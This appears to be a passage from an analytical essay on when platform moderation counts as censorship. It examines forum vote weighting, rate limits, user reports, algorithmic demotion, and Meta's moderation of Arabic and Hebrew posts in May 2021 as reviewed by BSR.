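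The calculation also assumes that readers ignore one another's votes. TurnTrout cites an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013), who added votes at random on a social news site. An early upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After an early downvote, users tended to correct the score. This is evidence against the claim that negative scores snowball, although comments that miss an early upvote may still fall behind. The site did not make highly rated posts more visible, so the experiment did not test that cause of snowballing. The writer gwern ran a similar experiment on LessWrong in 2013 with posts by eight authors and found no statistically significant effect, but the sample was small.

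Readers can lean against a comment without being biased. If 55% of them vote it down because its argument is weak, the system is working properly. The EA Forum's guide tells users not to strongly downvote something merely because they disagree with it, so a strong downvote cast for that reason is a mistake by the forum's own standard. Both sites also let users mark agreement or disagreement with a comment separately, without affecting its score. But voters don't have to give reasons, so the total can't show how many of them strongly downvoted merely because they disagreed.

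### Heavier votes for established users

On both forums, users can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down, and the weight of each depends on the voter's karma. jimrandomh and others give the weights for LessWrong, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same ones. The table shows some of the steps.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
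| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

These figures date from 2025. The EA Forum has since moved to new software, but its weights have probably stayed the same, because *EA Forum Update* told users that any large unannounced change would probably be an accident.

A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* objected that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The formula allows this only for someone with 500,000 karma. Another commenter noted that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000, so the actual maximum was 9.

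That is still enough for a few people to outvote many. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. A user called Jason replied with an imagined comment that gets nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Its score is 18 − 24 = −6, which Jason recalled as low enough to hide a comment. Three quarters of the voters upvoted it, and with equal votes it would have scored +6. The majority might not realise that they needed to use strong votes too.

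Jason suggested that the forum should count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding whether to hide something. The three downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would stay visible with a score of +5. He also wanted the forum to require more downvotes than upvotes before hiding anything. Both changes would leave experienced users with some extra influence but make it harder for a small group to end a discussion.

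Supporters of heavier votes think that people who have written many well-liked posts are good judges of other posts. Toby Tremlett wrote that the system helps make moderation sustainable, and that most posts with negative scores deserve them. The user titotal replied that high karma mostly goes to people who comment a lot in the forum's usual tone. If so, heavier votes protect the existing norms whether or not those norms are good. Schauer's view of censorship fits this dispute well, because the two sides disagree about who should have authority over what others see.

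Karma-weighted voting can also reinforce majority opinion. Users with popular opinions gain karma, which makes their votes heavier, and those votes bring more karma to people who agree with them. Knight Lee pointed out that if voting power rose in proportion to karma, a majority faction's advantage could keep doubling. The actual weights rise much more slowly, since a user who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 karma gains only three points on a strong vote. Lee proposed basing voting power on how many different people had upvoted or downvoted a user, so that heavy votes could not produce more heavy votes.

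Neel Nanda guessed that the penalty for dissent was fairly small, and another user, abrahamrowe, said there should be more evidence of it after so many years. Bob Jacobs answered that people who dislike the system leave, so they are missing from the debate. Jacobs reported losing voting power when people downvoted older posts after an argument about race. The forum bans such retaliation, but votes are normally private, and administrators check who cast them only when they suspect abuse. Another participant proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts match the opinions of the users with the most karma. That would be a useful start, though a match could also mean that those users write better posts or persuade people.

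### When votes limit how often someone can post

A posting limit affects what a user can write next, unlike hiding a comment, which affects what people can read. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (Raemon, 2023) describes rules that restrict users whose posts and comments score badly. As of January 2025, a user whose total karma was −1 or lower could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Anyone whose latest 20 contributions had a combined score of −5 or lower, with at least four downvoters, could write one comment a day. The strictest limit was one comment a week, for users with negative total karma who had lost at least 30 points on recent contributions, with at least five downvoters.

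Raemon compared the limit for users with negative karma to a spam filter and apologised in advance to newcomers it would catch unfairly. A LessWrong moderator wrote in *What's with all the bans recently* that a limit of one comment every three days is not a ban but "shares many important properties of a ban".

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from restricting another, but Raemon later conceded that it didn't work well. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their comments. Once four people have downvoted someone's recent comments for unrelated reasons, a fifth person's strong downvote can be enough to trigger the limit. Raemon suggested adding a separate button for "this person should be rate limited" and counting only those votes, which would distinguish people who dislike one comment from people who want its author to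 write less. A user who had been limited replied that voters wouldn't use the button objectively, because they wouldn't read enough of the author's history.

Some users are restricted from posting freely even though no one has voted against them. Under another LessWrong rule, users with less than 2,000 karma can write only three comments a day if their latest 20 contributions have a combined score of 1 or lower. One user who hit this limit attributed it to a period of commenting at night, presumably when fewer people were around to vote. If the same thing happened to everyone in a distant time zone, the rule would suppress a group of speakers without prejudice or even downvotes. Counting votes per reader would help, but it would still penalise people who write about subjects that few readers can judge.

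### User reports

Reporting a post differs from downvoting it because the user is asking the platform to act. Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie's *What Is a Flag For?* (2014) argues that reporting tools give users a very narrow vocabulary for complaints. A user can mark a post as offensive but has little room to explain why, and other users can't see or answer the complaint. Platforms get free help in finding bad posts and can cite users' reports to justify removing them. But a report doesn't show whether the user thinks the post broke a rule, dislikes its author or wants to win an argument.

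A reader who likes a post can also cancel a stranger's downvote with an upvote, but readers who find a reported post acceptable usually have no way to tell the platform. This makes reports easier than downvotes for a small group to exploit. Suppose a platform hides any post that gets 20 reports until someone reviews it, and an acceptable post has 50,000 readers, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting it. The post would get 10 reports on average and be hidden only about 0.3% of the time. If 15 more people agree to report it, the chance that it is hidden rises to 97%.

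Crawford and Gillespie describe a 2012 dispute in which critics accused Truth4Time, a conservative group, of organising its members to report pro-gay pages on Facebook. An administrator denied this and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were reporting its own posts. An outsider who saw only the number of reports couldn't tell which account was true.

Users in a campaign like the one the critics described are attempting censorship, even on Messina's definition, if they report posts to suppress an opinion that offends their moral or religious views. The platform's staff might know nothing about it, so an investigator should ask who reported the posts and whether they coordinated, as well as what the platform intended.

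Platforms can have a person review a post before hiding it, but harmful posts then stay up longer. They can also give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports reviewers rejected. This helps with people who report everything they dislike, but not with a prejudice that the reviewers share.

Reports and votes can also affect posts that nobody reported or voted on, if a platform uses them as training data. X's ranker multiplies the predicted probability of a report by −234. Suppose a reporting campaign against posts in one dialect leads the ranker to raise that probability for similar posts from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The penalty grows from about 0.023 to 0.117, an increase of more than a third of the village-fair photograph's score in the first example (0.260). How far a campaign could shift the predictions depends on how many other reports the model is trained on and whether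 the platform removes coordinated reports from the data.

When a platform trains on user reports, the people who report posts become labellers, though nobody chose them or gave them shared instructions. Their reports reflect the views of people who bother to complain more than those of readers in general. Before training on the reports, the platform could compare them with the judgements of a random sample of readers. If the sample finds most of the reported dialect posts acceptable, the reports are a poor guide to what breaks the rules, although they may still correctly predict who will complain.

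### Whether members consent by joining

Yudkowsky tells people who object to a community's moderators that joining is voluntary and anyone can leave. By the same argument, members accept the voting rule when they join, so they can't complain of censorship when it goes against them. This argument has some force on a small forum. LessWrong publishes its vote weights and posting limits, and people who dislike them can talk elsewhere. EA Forum users, for instance, can go to a Reddit community where every vote counts the same, though one participant in Howard's poll thought the discussion there was not great.

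But members can accept a rule without accepting every use of it. A chess player who enters a tournament agrees to lose if checkmated, but not to let two opponents fix their games. Someone who joins the EA Forum agrees that readers may vote posts down, but under the forum's guidelines readers are supposed to judge each post on its merits. An author who receives retaliatory votes can therefore object to them without rejecting the system. Rules also change after people join. LessWrong introduced its automatic posting limits in 2023, when some members had been there for more than a decade. They could have left, but staying is weaker evidence of consent if leaving means losing an audience, a reputation and years of conversations. It is weaker still on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never seen the ranking rule.

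Departures also make the remaining members look more satisfied. Suppose 60 of 100 members like a voting rule and 40 dislike it. If half of those who dislike it leave, approval rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of current members would therefore overstate how widely the rule had been accepted, and an accurate one would have to include those who left.

Something can be censorship even when the author has fully consented to it. A soldier may agree, on enlisting, that officers will read letters home and black out place names. This may be justified, but the officers are still censoring the letters. Consent matters more to whether the author has been wronged. It can also provide the standard that a charge of bias needs. If members agreed that votes should reflect quality, they can use that agreement to criticise votes that reflect something else.

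## Telling it apart from deliberate moderation policy

Platforms also demote posts on purpose, even when no user has complained. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting fake cures. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) calls this practice *reduction* and describes similar policies at Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok, LinkedIn and Reddit.

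### Demotion on purpose

A platform can reduce a post's reach in several ways. It can leave the post out of the pool of candidates for a feed, so the feed never recommends it, however far someone scrolls. It can keep the post in the pool but lower its score, though people whose viewing history closely matches it may still see it. Or it can do either only for certain users, such as teenagers or people in one region.

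Platforms usually rely on classifiers to find posts to demote. YouTube pays people to rate videos and trains a classifier on their ratings. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to reuse its removal classifiers and demote posts that score just below the threshold for removal. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9 and demotes those between 0.7 and 0.9. If the classifier gives friendly posts in one dialect a score of 0.75, the platform will demote them under a policy that never mentions dialects. A demotion can therefore result from both a deliberate policy and a classifier's mistake.

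In 2018, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company doesn't tighten its rules and remove such posts. Wherever Facebook draws the line, he wrote, people engage more with posts that come close to it, even if they say afterwards that they disliked them. Gillespie is not convinced by this theory. In informal conversations, platform employees gave Gillespie a less flattering reason, that demotion is politically safer than removal. A platform can also keep earning money from people who seek out the demoted posts.

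TikTok's published guidelines, attached to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), include detailed rules about what it won't recommend in For You, its main feed. Adults may post hostile, profane language about a private individual or discuss their own continuing struggle with disordered eating, but TikTok keeps both out of the feed. It also keeps out everything posted by people under 16.

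Unlike unintended suppression, TikTok's rule on disordered eating has an author, a stated reason and wording that people can contest. TikTok justifies its feed rules by pointing out that its audience ranges from teenagers to great-grandparents. A user whose video drops out of the feed could argue that the rule isolates people who need support, or that it doesn't cover the video because the video was about recovery. But if a classifier is accidentally biased against a dialect, nobody decided to demote the dialect, so there is no justification to challenge and no rule to repeal. Speakers can appeal each wrongful flag, but a successful appeal restores only one post.

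Some policies have an author and a reason but can't be contested because nobody outside the company knows about them. YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for a few months or more before it announced the policy. Published rules can help show that a company did not adopt a bias on purpose. TikTok's guidelines let members of a targeted group reclaim slurs in ways that don't degrade anyone, so a classifier that demoted such posts would be misapplying TikTok's policy. However, a company could publish a rule it doesn't intend to follow.

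Deliberate demotion can count as censorship on Messina's definition, for instance when a platform hides posts because they could cost it money, though the demotion may still be justified.

### Four versions of the same classifier

The difference between policy and accident is one of degree, because a company can discover an accident and decide to keep it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 6% of acceptable posts in one dialect and 2% of other acceptable posts, and the platform halves the reach of every post it flags. Acceptable posts in the dialect then lose 3% of their reach to false flags, and other acceptable posts lose 1%. These figures are the same in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in what the platform knew and wanted.

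| What the platform knew and wanted | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have known about the bias | Error |
| A test would have revealed the bias, but nobody ran one | Negligence |
| Someone told the managers, and they left it alone | Tolerated harm |
| The managers kept the bias because they liked the result | Censorship |

The second column assumes an intent-based definition. On the biased-sorting definition, all four versions can be censorship, because in each the platform controls the classifier and the posts lose the same readers. The versions then differ only in how much blame the platform deserves.

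A blameless error usually doesn't stay blameless for long. Suppose a greeting that sounds like a threat becomes popular in the dialect a week after the classifier's launch. No earlier test could have caught the problem, but a routine check the following month would. If the platform never runs such checks, its error becomes negligence even though the classifier hasn't changed. A company also can't easily claim ignorance of a bias that researchers have already documented. Since Sap and colleagues published their results in 2019, any company that trains a hate speech classifier on American posts has had reason to test it on African American English. Ignorance is a more plausible defense for a small dialect that nobody has studied.

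Some companies might avoid a test because they would rather not know the result. This is worse than forgetting to run one, since they suspect it would find bias, but it doesn't mean they want posts in the dialect to lose readers.

Once managers know about a bias, their reasons for letting it continue matter. If they start collecting new labels at once and the work takes three months, they can hardly avoid some further harm. Neglecting a known bias doesn't make suppression an aim, but keeping it because advertisers dislike the dialect does. The platform runs the classifier on every new post, so managers who keep running it in order to have less of the dialect are acting for that purpose, even if they never change the classifier.

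Managers may also have mixed motives, liking the result and disliking the cost of a repair. The company's handling of similar faults can help separate these motives. If it fixed an equally expensive bias against another dialect within two weeks but left this one for a year, cost is probably not the whole explanation.

### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

The *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die.

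If all the civilians had left beforehand, the bomber who meant to kill them would have failed, but the one with another aim would still have succeeded. A similar test works for the managers. If the bias vanished at no cost, managers who liked it would lose something they wanted, but managers who merely tolerated it would not.

Causing a foreseen but unintended harm is justified, however, only if the good end is important enough to outweigh the harm and whoever pursues it tries to keep the harm small. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that trying to keep the harm small can require people to take on extra risk or give up some of the benefit. Suppose the classifier catches 8,000 abusive posts a month and wrongly flags 600 acceptable posts in the dialect. The platform might reasonably keep the classifier on if switching it off were the only way to avoid these mistakes. Its defence would be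 much weaker if it could avoid 400 of them by paying for a modest number of new labels, even though it never wanted posts in the dialect to lose readers.

Judgements about intention are also easily biased. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a worker. Someone might call the death a side effect if the bystander was saving five other workers, but intended if the bystander was saving a rare wildflower, even though the bystander doesn't need the worker to die in either case. Similarly, people who learn that a platform kept a biased classifier to save a trivial sum may conclude that it meant to silence the dialect. They have good reason to condemn the choice, but they would need more evidence to say that the platform wanted the result.

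### Whether knowing about errors amounts to intent

A platform accused of tolerating a bias can reply that every large moderation system makes mistakes, so knowing about them can't by itself amount to intent. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) supports this reply with figures from Facebook, which took action on about 1.1 million pieces of content a day in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. An error rate of just 1% would have meant 11,000 mistakes a day. Software now makes many of these decisions, and platforms use it fully expecting some errors. TikTok (2025) reported that automation accounted for over 85% of its removals.

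In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its software hampered volunteers who were organising mask sewing for medical workers, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. Facebook could have predicted both kinds of mistake without wanting either.

The reply refutes the view that knowing about errors is enough for intent. If it were, everyone who used a spam filter would intend to lose some genuine messages. But Douek also stresses that people design moderation systems and decide which errors to prefer, so a platform is still responsible for that choice. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Gillespie argues that it is not clear platforms should automate moderation, even if they could do so effectively.

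A system's overall error rate also doesn't show how its errors are distributed across groups. Suppose 10% of acceptable posts are in the dialect. One classifier wrongly flags 3% of acceptable posts in every group. Another wrongly flags 12% of acceptable posts in the dialect and 2% of the rest. Both have an overall false positive rate of 3%. That rate might be justified because some errors have to be tolerated, but this doesn't explain why the second classifier wrongly flags posts in the dialect so much more often. The platform needs a further reason for that, such as evidence that spreading the errors more evenly would let through far more abuse.

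Published figures often don't show which groups the errors affect. TikTok says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. That figure can't include mistakes TikTok never discovered, and it doesn't compare groups of speakers. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors is not enough and that lawmakers should pay more attention to decisions made before any particular case arises. For the dialect, these decisions would include who labels the posts, which groups the company tests for and where it sets the threshold.

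### Responsibility spread over many people

A company's knowledge and actions are usually divided among its employees. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the *problem of many hands*. Suppose 300 labellers each mistake five friendly posts for insults, an engineer picks a low threshold and a manager chooses a severe penalty. Together they cause 40,000 wrongful demotions, a number that none of them could have foreseen alone. Demotion may be especially prone to this problem because, as Gillespie points out, it falls between the teams that police content and the teams that design recommendations.

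Braham and van Hees distinguish a *responsibility void*, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility is fragmented if the labellers were careless and the manager never considered a milder penalty, but there may be a void if everyone took reasonable care.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people accept excuses too readily. Ignorance excuses someone only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An engineer isn't excused because anyone else would have picked the same threshold, since every possible replacement could say the same and then nobody would be responsible.

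People who know about a flaw in an organisation and have the power to fix it may be responsible for the harm if they do nothing. This covers the managers who heard about the bias and left it alone, but not a tester who reported it and had no authority to change the classifier. Thompson concedes that the blame individuals fairly deserve is often much less than the harm the organisation caused. The proposed remedy is to appoint people whose job is to find such flaws and get them fixed, so that if they fail, everyone knows who should have acted. These people need to be independent but also know the organisation well, which is difficult because much of that knowledge comes from friendly colleagues.

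### Young on structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame, even when correctly assigned, leaves out part of our responsibility. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) discusses clothes made in sweatshops. Factory owners who break labour laws are to blame, but exporters put pressure on them, well-known brands put pressure on the exporters, and the brands' customers buy the clothes. Young calls the usual approach the *liability model*. It assigns responsibility to those who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and by implication clears everyone else. Young adds a *social connection model*, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they did not direct the process or intend its results.

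This model fits the earlier example of a ranker that shows posts in a minority dialect to few outsiders because outsiders rarely reply to them. Perhaps nobody is at fault, but the platform, the advertisers who pay for engagement and the readers who skip unfamiliar spelling all contribute to the result. Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that those in a better position to change things have greater obligations. The platform would therefore have a greater obligation than any reader.

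A disadvantage is a structural injustice in Young's sense only if the process behind it puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. A 3% loss of reach on one platform would hardly qualify, but a much larger loss on every platform where people look for work and take part in politics might.

*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the objection that Young's model of responsibility plays down culpability, in this case the American public's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. A platform could exploit this by telling users that everyone shares responsibility for a biased feed. But Young says explicitly that her model is not meant to replace blame. Managers who keep a bias because they like its effects are still culpable, whatever their users ought to do about it.

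### Whether secrecy is a separate wrong

Removing a post usually leaves a visible gap, but a demoted post just gets fewer readers. Gillespie adds that there is no normal level of reach to compare it with. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), an essay on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Étienne Brown asks whether keeping demotion secret wrongs anyone.

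Brown uses *hidden moderation* to mean limiting a post's spread, without notifying its author, because the platform considers the post undesirable or in breach or near-breach of its rules. That judgement can come from a moderation model, so a platform that silently demotes posts because a biased classifier flagged them is practising hidden moderation, even if nobody could have known about the bias. The company chose to keep the demotions secret, though it didn't choose the bias. The definition excludes posts that rank low only because an algorithm predicts that few people will engage with them.

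One argument against hidden moderation is that it violates the author's rights. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions with power over them, because they need to know the rules to follow them and to challenge mistakes. Platforms could easily provide explanations, since their staff can typically already look up the restrictions on a post. But some philosophers doubt that this right exists, and Vredenburgh applies it only to institutions that people can't easily avoid. Brown thinks that large platforms may qualify, because a politician could hardly win office without them, but does not rely on the argument about rights.

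Brown's main argument is that citizens of a democracy have a duty to help make its institutions just, and to do that they need to know whether platforms give different speakers a fair chance to influence politics. A company that willingly keeps citizens ignorant of this, and benefits from doing so, makes their duty harder to fulfil and so wrongs them, including those who never use the platform. Everyone knows that platforms demote posts, but this doesn't help much because people can't tell whose posts they demote or how often.

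If this is right, secrecy and suppression are separate wrongs. A company that announced a rule against posts in a dialect would suppress them unjustly but openly. If it instead demoted spam secretly, using the same standard for everyone, it might treat every author fairly, but the public couldn't check. Secrecy can also prolong suppression, because authors who don't know their posts were flagged can't report mistakes.

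Brown allows exceptions. For example, a platform shouldn't tell a 40-year-old who repeatedly tries to befriend 14-year-olds that it has restricted his account. The argument also seems to apply to ordinary ranking, which is a more difficult problem. If citizens need to know whether political influence is fairly distributed, an undisclosed change in ranking weights that halves one party's audience matters as much as a hidden penalty. Brown could accept this, but platforms would then have to disclose much more than their moderation decisions.

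Notifying authors would not be enough to reveal every bias either, because few authors write enough posts to tell a biased classifier from bad luck, though a researcher with the records of thousands of authors could. Brown suggests that it might be enough for companies to publish their internal research, but doubts that they have much incentive to do so. Brown therefore leans towards letting all users see the history of restrictions on any post or account. This would make comparisons easier, but it could embarrass an author whose post the platform had mistakenly flagged as offensive, because the public would see the flag.

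TikTok's practice falls between secrecy and full notice. TikTok notifies users when it removes their content and gives the reason. When it makes a video ineligible for the For You feed, the creator can see the reason and appeal, but only through the analytics menu, after turning analytics on. A creator who has never turned analytics on could lose most of a video's potential audience under a published rule without learning that the rule was the cause.

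## Judging a real case: Arabic and Hebrew posts on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting, with Hamas firing rockets at Israel and Israel carrying out airstrikes on Gaza. Many users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing Palestinians' posts or showing them to fewer people, while others complained that antisemitic posts and calls for violence were staying up. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in September 2022.

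### What BSR could measure

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on moderation in both languages. Outside researchers rarely get such access. But BSR judged the data not good enough to publish in detail, so readers learn which language fared worse without learning by how much.

BSR also had no "ground truth" for how often Meta should have acted in each language. There was data on how common rule-breaking posts were in whole language markets, such as Arabic, but not in Israel and Palestine.

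Meta wrongly removed posts and penalised users, which BSR calls *over-enforcement*, and failed to act on real violations, which it calls *under-enforcement*. Arabic posts had more over-enforcement per user, though Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts. Hebrew posts had more under-enforcement, according to internal interviews and documents, but Meta had no specific measure of it. Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Organisations that monitor antisemitism recorded clear violations that stayed online, although BSR couldn't verify their data. Outside interviewees reported that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis.

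Wrongful removals per user are a weaker measure of bias than the false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers each write 20 acceptable posts about the conflict, 1,000 Hebrew speakers each write 10, and Meta wrongly removes 3% of these posts in each language. The Arabic speakers lose 600 posts and the Hebrew speakers 300, although an acceptable post is equally likely to be removed in either language. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers but acknowledged that it couldn't adjust for differences in how often posts broke the rules. Its findings about the causes are therefore better evidence of bias than the gap in removals between the languages.

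### The causes

Meta's software detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's policies on terrorist organisations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The lack of a Hebrew classifier spared Hebrew speakers some wrongful flags, but it also left more abuse in Hebrew online. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Adding a Hebrew classifier would narrow the gap in wrongful removals partly by causing more of them in Hebrew, and it would not restore any Palestinian's post.

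The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and Meta trained the classifiers on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood it. The classifiers probably copied those reviewers' mistakes. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand what they read, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. BSR didn't measure the difference in accuracy but recommended that Meta investigate it. Meta also had too few reviewers in both languages when the number of cases rose, to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days.

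Terrorism law also contributed. American companies may not give "material support" to foreign organisations that the US government designates as terrorist, and a disproportionate share of the people and groups designated worldwide identify as Muslim. Meta's policy also banned praise of designated organisations, with severe penalties. Hamas, a designated organisation, governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising it as a government. A Gazan could therefore break the rule by thanking the local authorities for repairing a road, while an Israeli who thanked a city council would not. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have produced this difference. Civil society groups told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing from Meta's list, which BSR thought might result in discrimination.

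Wrongful removals also affected users' later posts. Each removal could put a *strike* on the user's account, and strikes made the account less visible. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but false strikes stayed on the accounts of people who never appealed. Meta told users when their accounts became harder to find in search, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds.

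A strike system can turn a modest difference in error rates into a large difference in reach. Suppose a platform restricts an account after three strikes, and two users each write 20 acceptable posts. If the platform wrongly removes 2% of posts in one user's dialect and 6% in the other's, and the errors are independent, the first user has a 0.7% chance of a restriction and the second an 11.5% chance. Tripling the error rate makes a restriction about 16 times as likely.

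An outsourced worker, not a classifier, made the best-known mistake by adding #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The worker was updating it from a US Treasury Department list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. People on Instagram and Facebook had been using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. The block hid the hashtag from search results. Users reported it on 11 May, and Meta published an explanation the next day. BSR blamed a lack of oversight.

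Some users lost reach for reasons unrelated to their language. Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the area to lower the risk of violence, and two worldwide faults on Instagram affected the reach of stories on 5 and 6 May. A Palestinian whose audience shrank that month couldn't have known which cause was responsible.

### Intentional and unintentional bias

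The Oversight Board hadn't defined bias, so BSR wrote its own definitions. It called bias intentional when "some people are deliberately treated differently than others", and unintentional when policies and processes look neutral, or exist to comply with the law, but affect some people differently. BSR "did not identify intentional bias at Meta writ large or among employees individually", and found no evidence of racial, ethnic, national or religious animus in the teams that govern content. It did identify "various instances of unintentional bias" affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

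BSR found no intentional bias, which is some evidence that there was none but doesn't rule it out. Much of BSR's evidence came from Meta, and BSR warned readers not to treat its findings as an audit.

The definition of unintentional bias is very broad, because it doesn't require a standard for how people should fare. If Meta had removed praise of Hamas without error, Palestinians would still have lost more posts than Israelis, and BSR could have called this unintentional bias. Someone who measures bias against a stated standard would have to show that the rule, or the list behind it, was unfair before calling the result biased. The dialect errors don't require that argument, because Meta's own rules allowed the posts.

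### Whether years of warnings make bias intentional

About 70 civil society groups welcomed the review but rejected its distinction between intentional and unintentional bias. In a joint statement on the website of Human Rights Watch, a signatory, they argued that they had been warning Meta for years about its treatment of Palestinians and that, because it hadn't taken appropriate action, "the unintentional became intentional". The digital rights group Access Now separately said that Meta knew about its biases and "therefore the negligence cannot be unintentional".

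The groups are right that BSR's two categories don't cover harm that a company knows about and lets continue. But years of warnings don't show that Meta wanted Palestinians to lose readers, and neglect explains some of BSR's other findings better. For example, Meta also lacked speakers of several small European languages in which antisemitic posts appeared, and a wish to silence Palestinians wouldn't explain that gap.

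The groups' complaint about the Israeli government bears more directly on intention. They said that Israel's cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of voluntary removal requests a year, that Meta has historically complied with about 90% of them, and that BSR underestimated this influence. If officials made such requests to suppress criticism, someone intended the suppression even if Meta's reviewers applied the rules in good faith. The 90% figure doesn't show whether this happened, because officials may have picked posts that clearly broke the rules, or reviewers may have deferred to them. An independent check of a random sample of the removed posts would help show which explanation is right.

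### What Meta has done since

Meta did not fully accept BSR's findings. In *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, a short summary of the review, Meta repeated that there was no evidence of intentional bias, but it described an "unintentional impact" on Palestinian and Arab communities where BSR had described unintentional bias. In its formal response, Meta (2022) said that publishing the response was not an admission of any of the findings.

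Meta nonetheless agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and promised to study another six. It declined to fund research on how terrorism law should apply to social media. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun requiring its own staff to approve hashtags and keywords that contractors wanted to block.

Meta later changed its terrorism policy and addressed the dialect problem. Meta (2024) reported that it had replaced its ban on "praise" with one on "glorification" after hearing that the old rule was too broad, and that it now allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. It also stopped giving strikes for some unclear references, though it still removed the posts. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. BSR had recommended better routing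 26 months earlier, before the war in Gaza began. Meta was already exploring the idea in 2022, so it seems to have been slow to make the change rather than unwilling.

Civil society groups remained dissatisfied. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital rights organisation, credited Meta with some positive steps but asked for full implementation. A joint letter to Meta, published as Article 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), called the company's action insufficient.

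In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. It said it was already doing four of these before the review, and it had promised to carry out at least one of the others only in part. It is still working on publishing the number of removals that governments request, which outsiders need to assess the complaint about Israel's cyber unit. It has dropped plans to explain strikes in more detail and to track hate speech by the group attacked. Without that tracking, Meta can't tell whether it misses antisemitic posts more often than anti-Palestinian ones. The company expects the new routing to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates for Palestinian Arabic, so outsiders can't check whether the gap has closed.

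### Whether it was censorship

The answer depends on the cause, so the table lists each cause separately and applies two definitions of censorship. Messina's definition requires an attempt to suppress content for certain reasons. The biased-sorting definition requires unjustified suppression of some speakers or views, whether or not anyone intends it.

| What happened | Messina's definition | Biased sorting |
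|---|---|---|
| Meta correctly removed praise of Hamas under its policy | Yes, because Meta meant to suppress it as dangerous | Only if the policy or the list was an unfair standard |
| Meta wrongly removed acceptable posts in Palestinian Arabic | Arguably for each post, but not for the tilt against the dialect | Yes, if the error rate was higher than for other posts |
| Meta ran a classifier in Arabic but not in Hebrew | Not for the difference between the languages | Yes, if nothing justified policing Arabic more closely |
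| False strikes reduced the reach of later posts | Arguably for each account, but not for the tilt | Yes, if false strikes fell more heavily on Palestinians |
| A worker blocked #AlAqsa | Arguably | Yes |
| Meta limited all repeatedly reshared posts | No | No |

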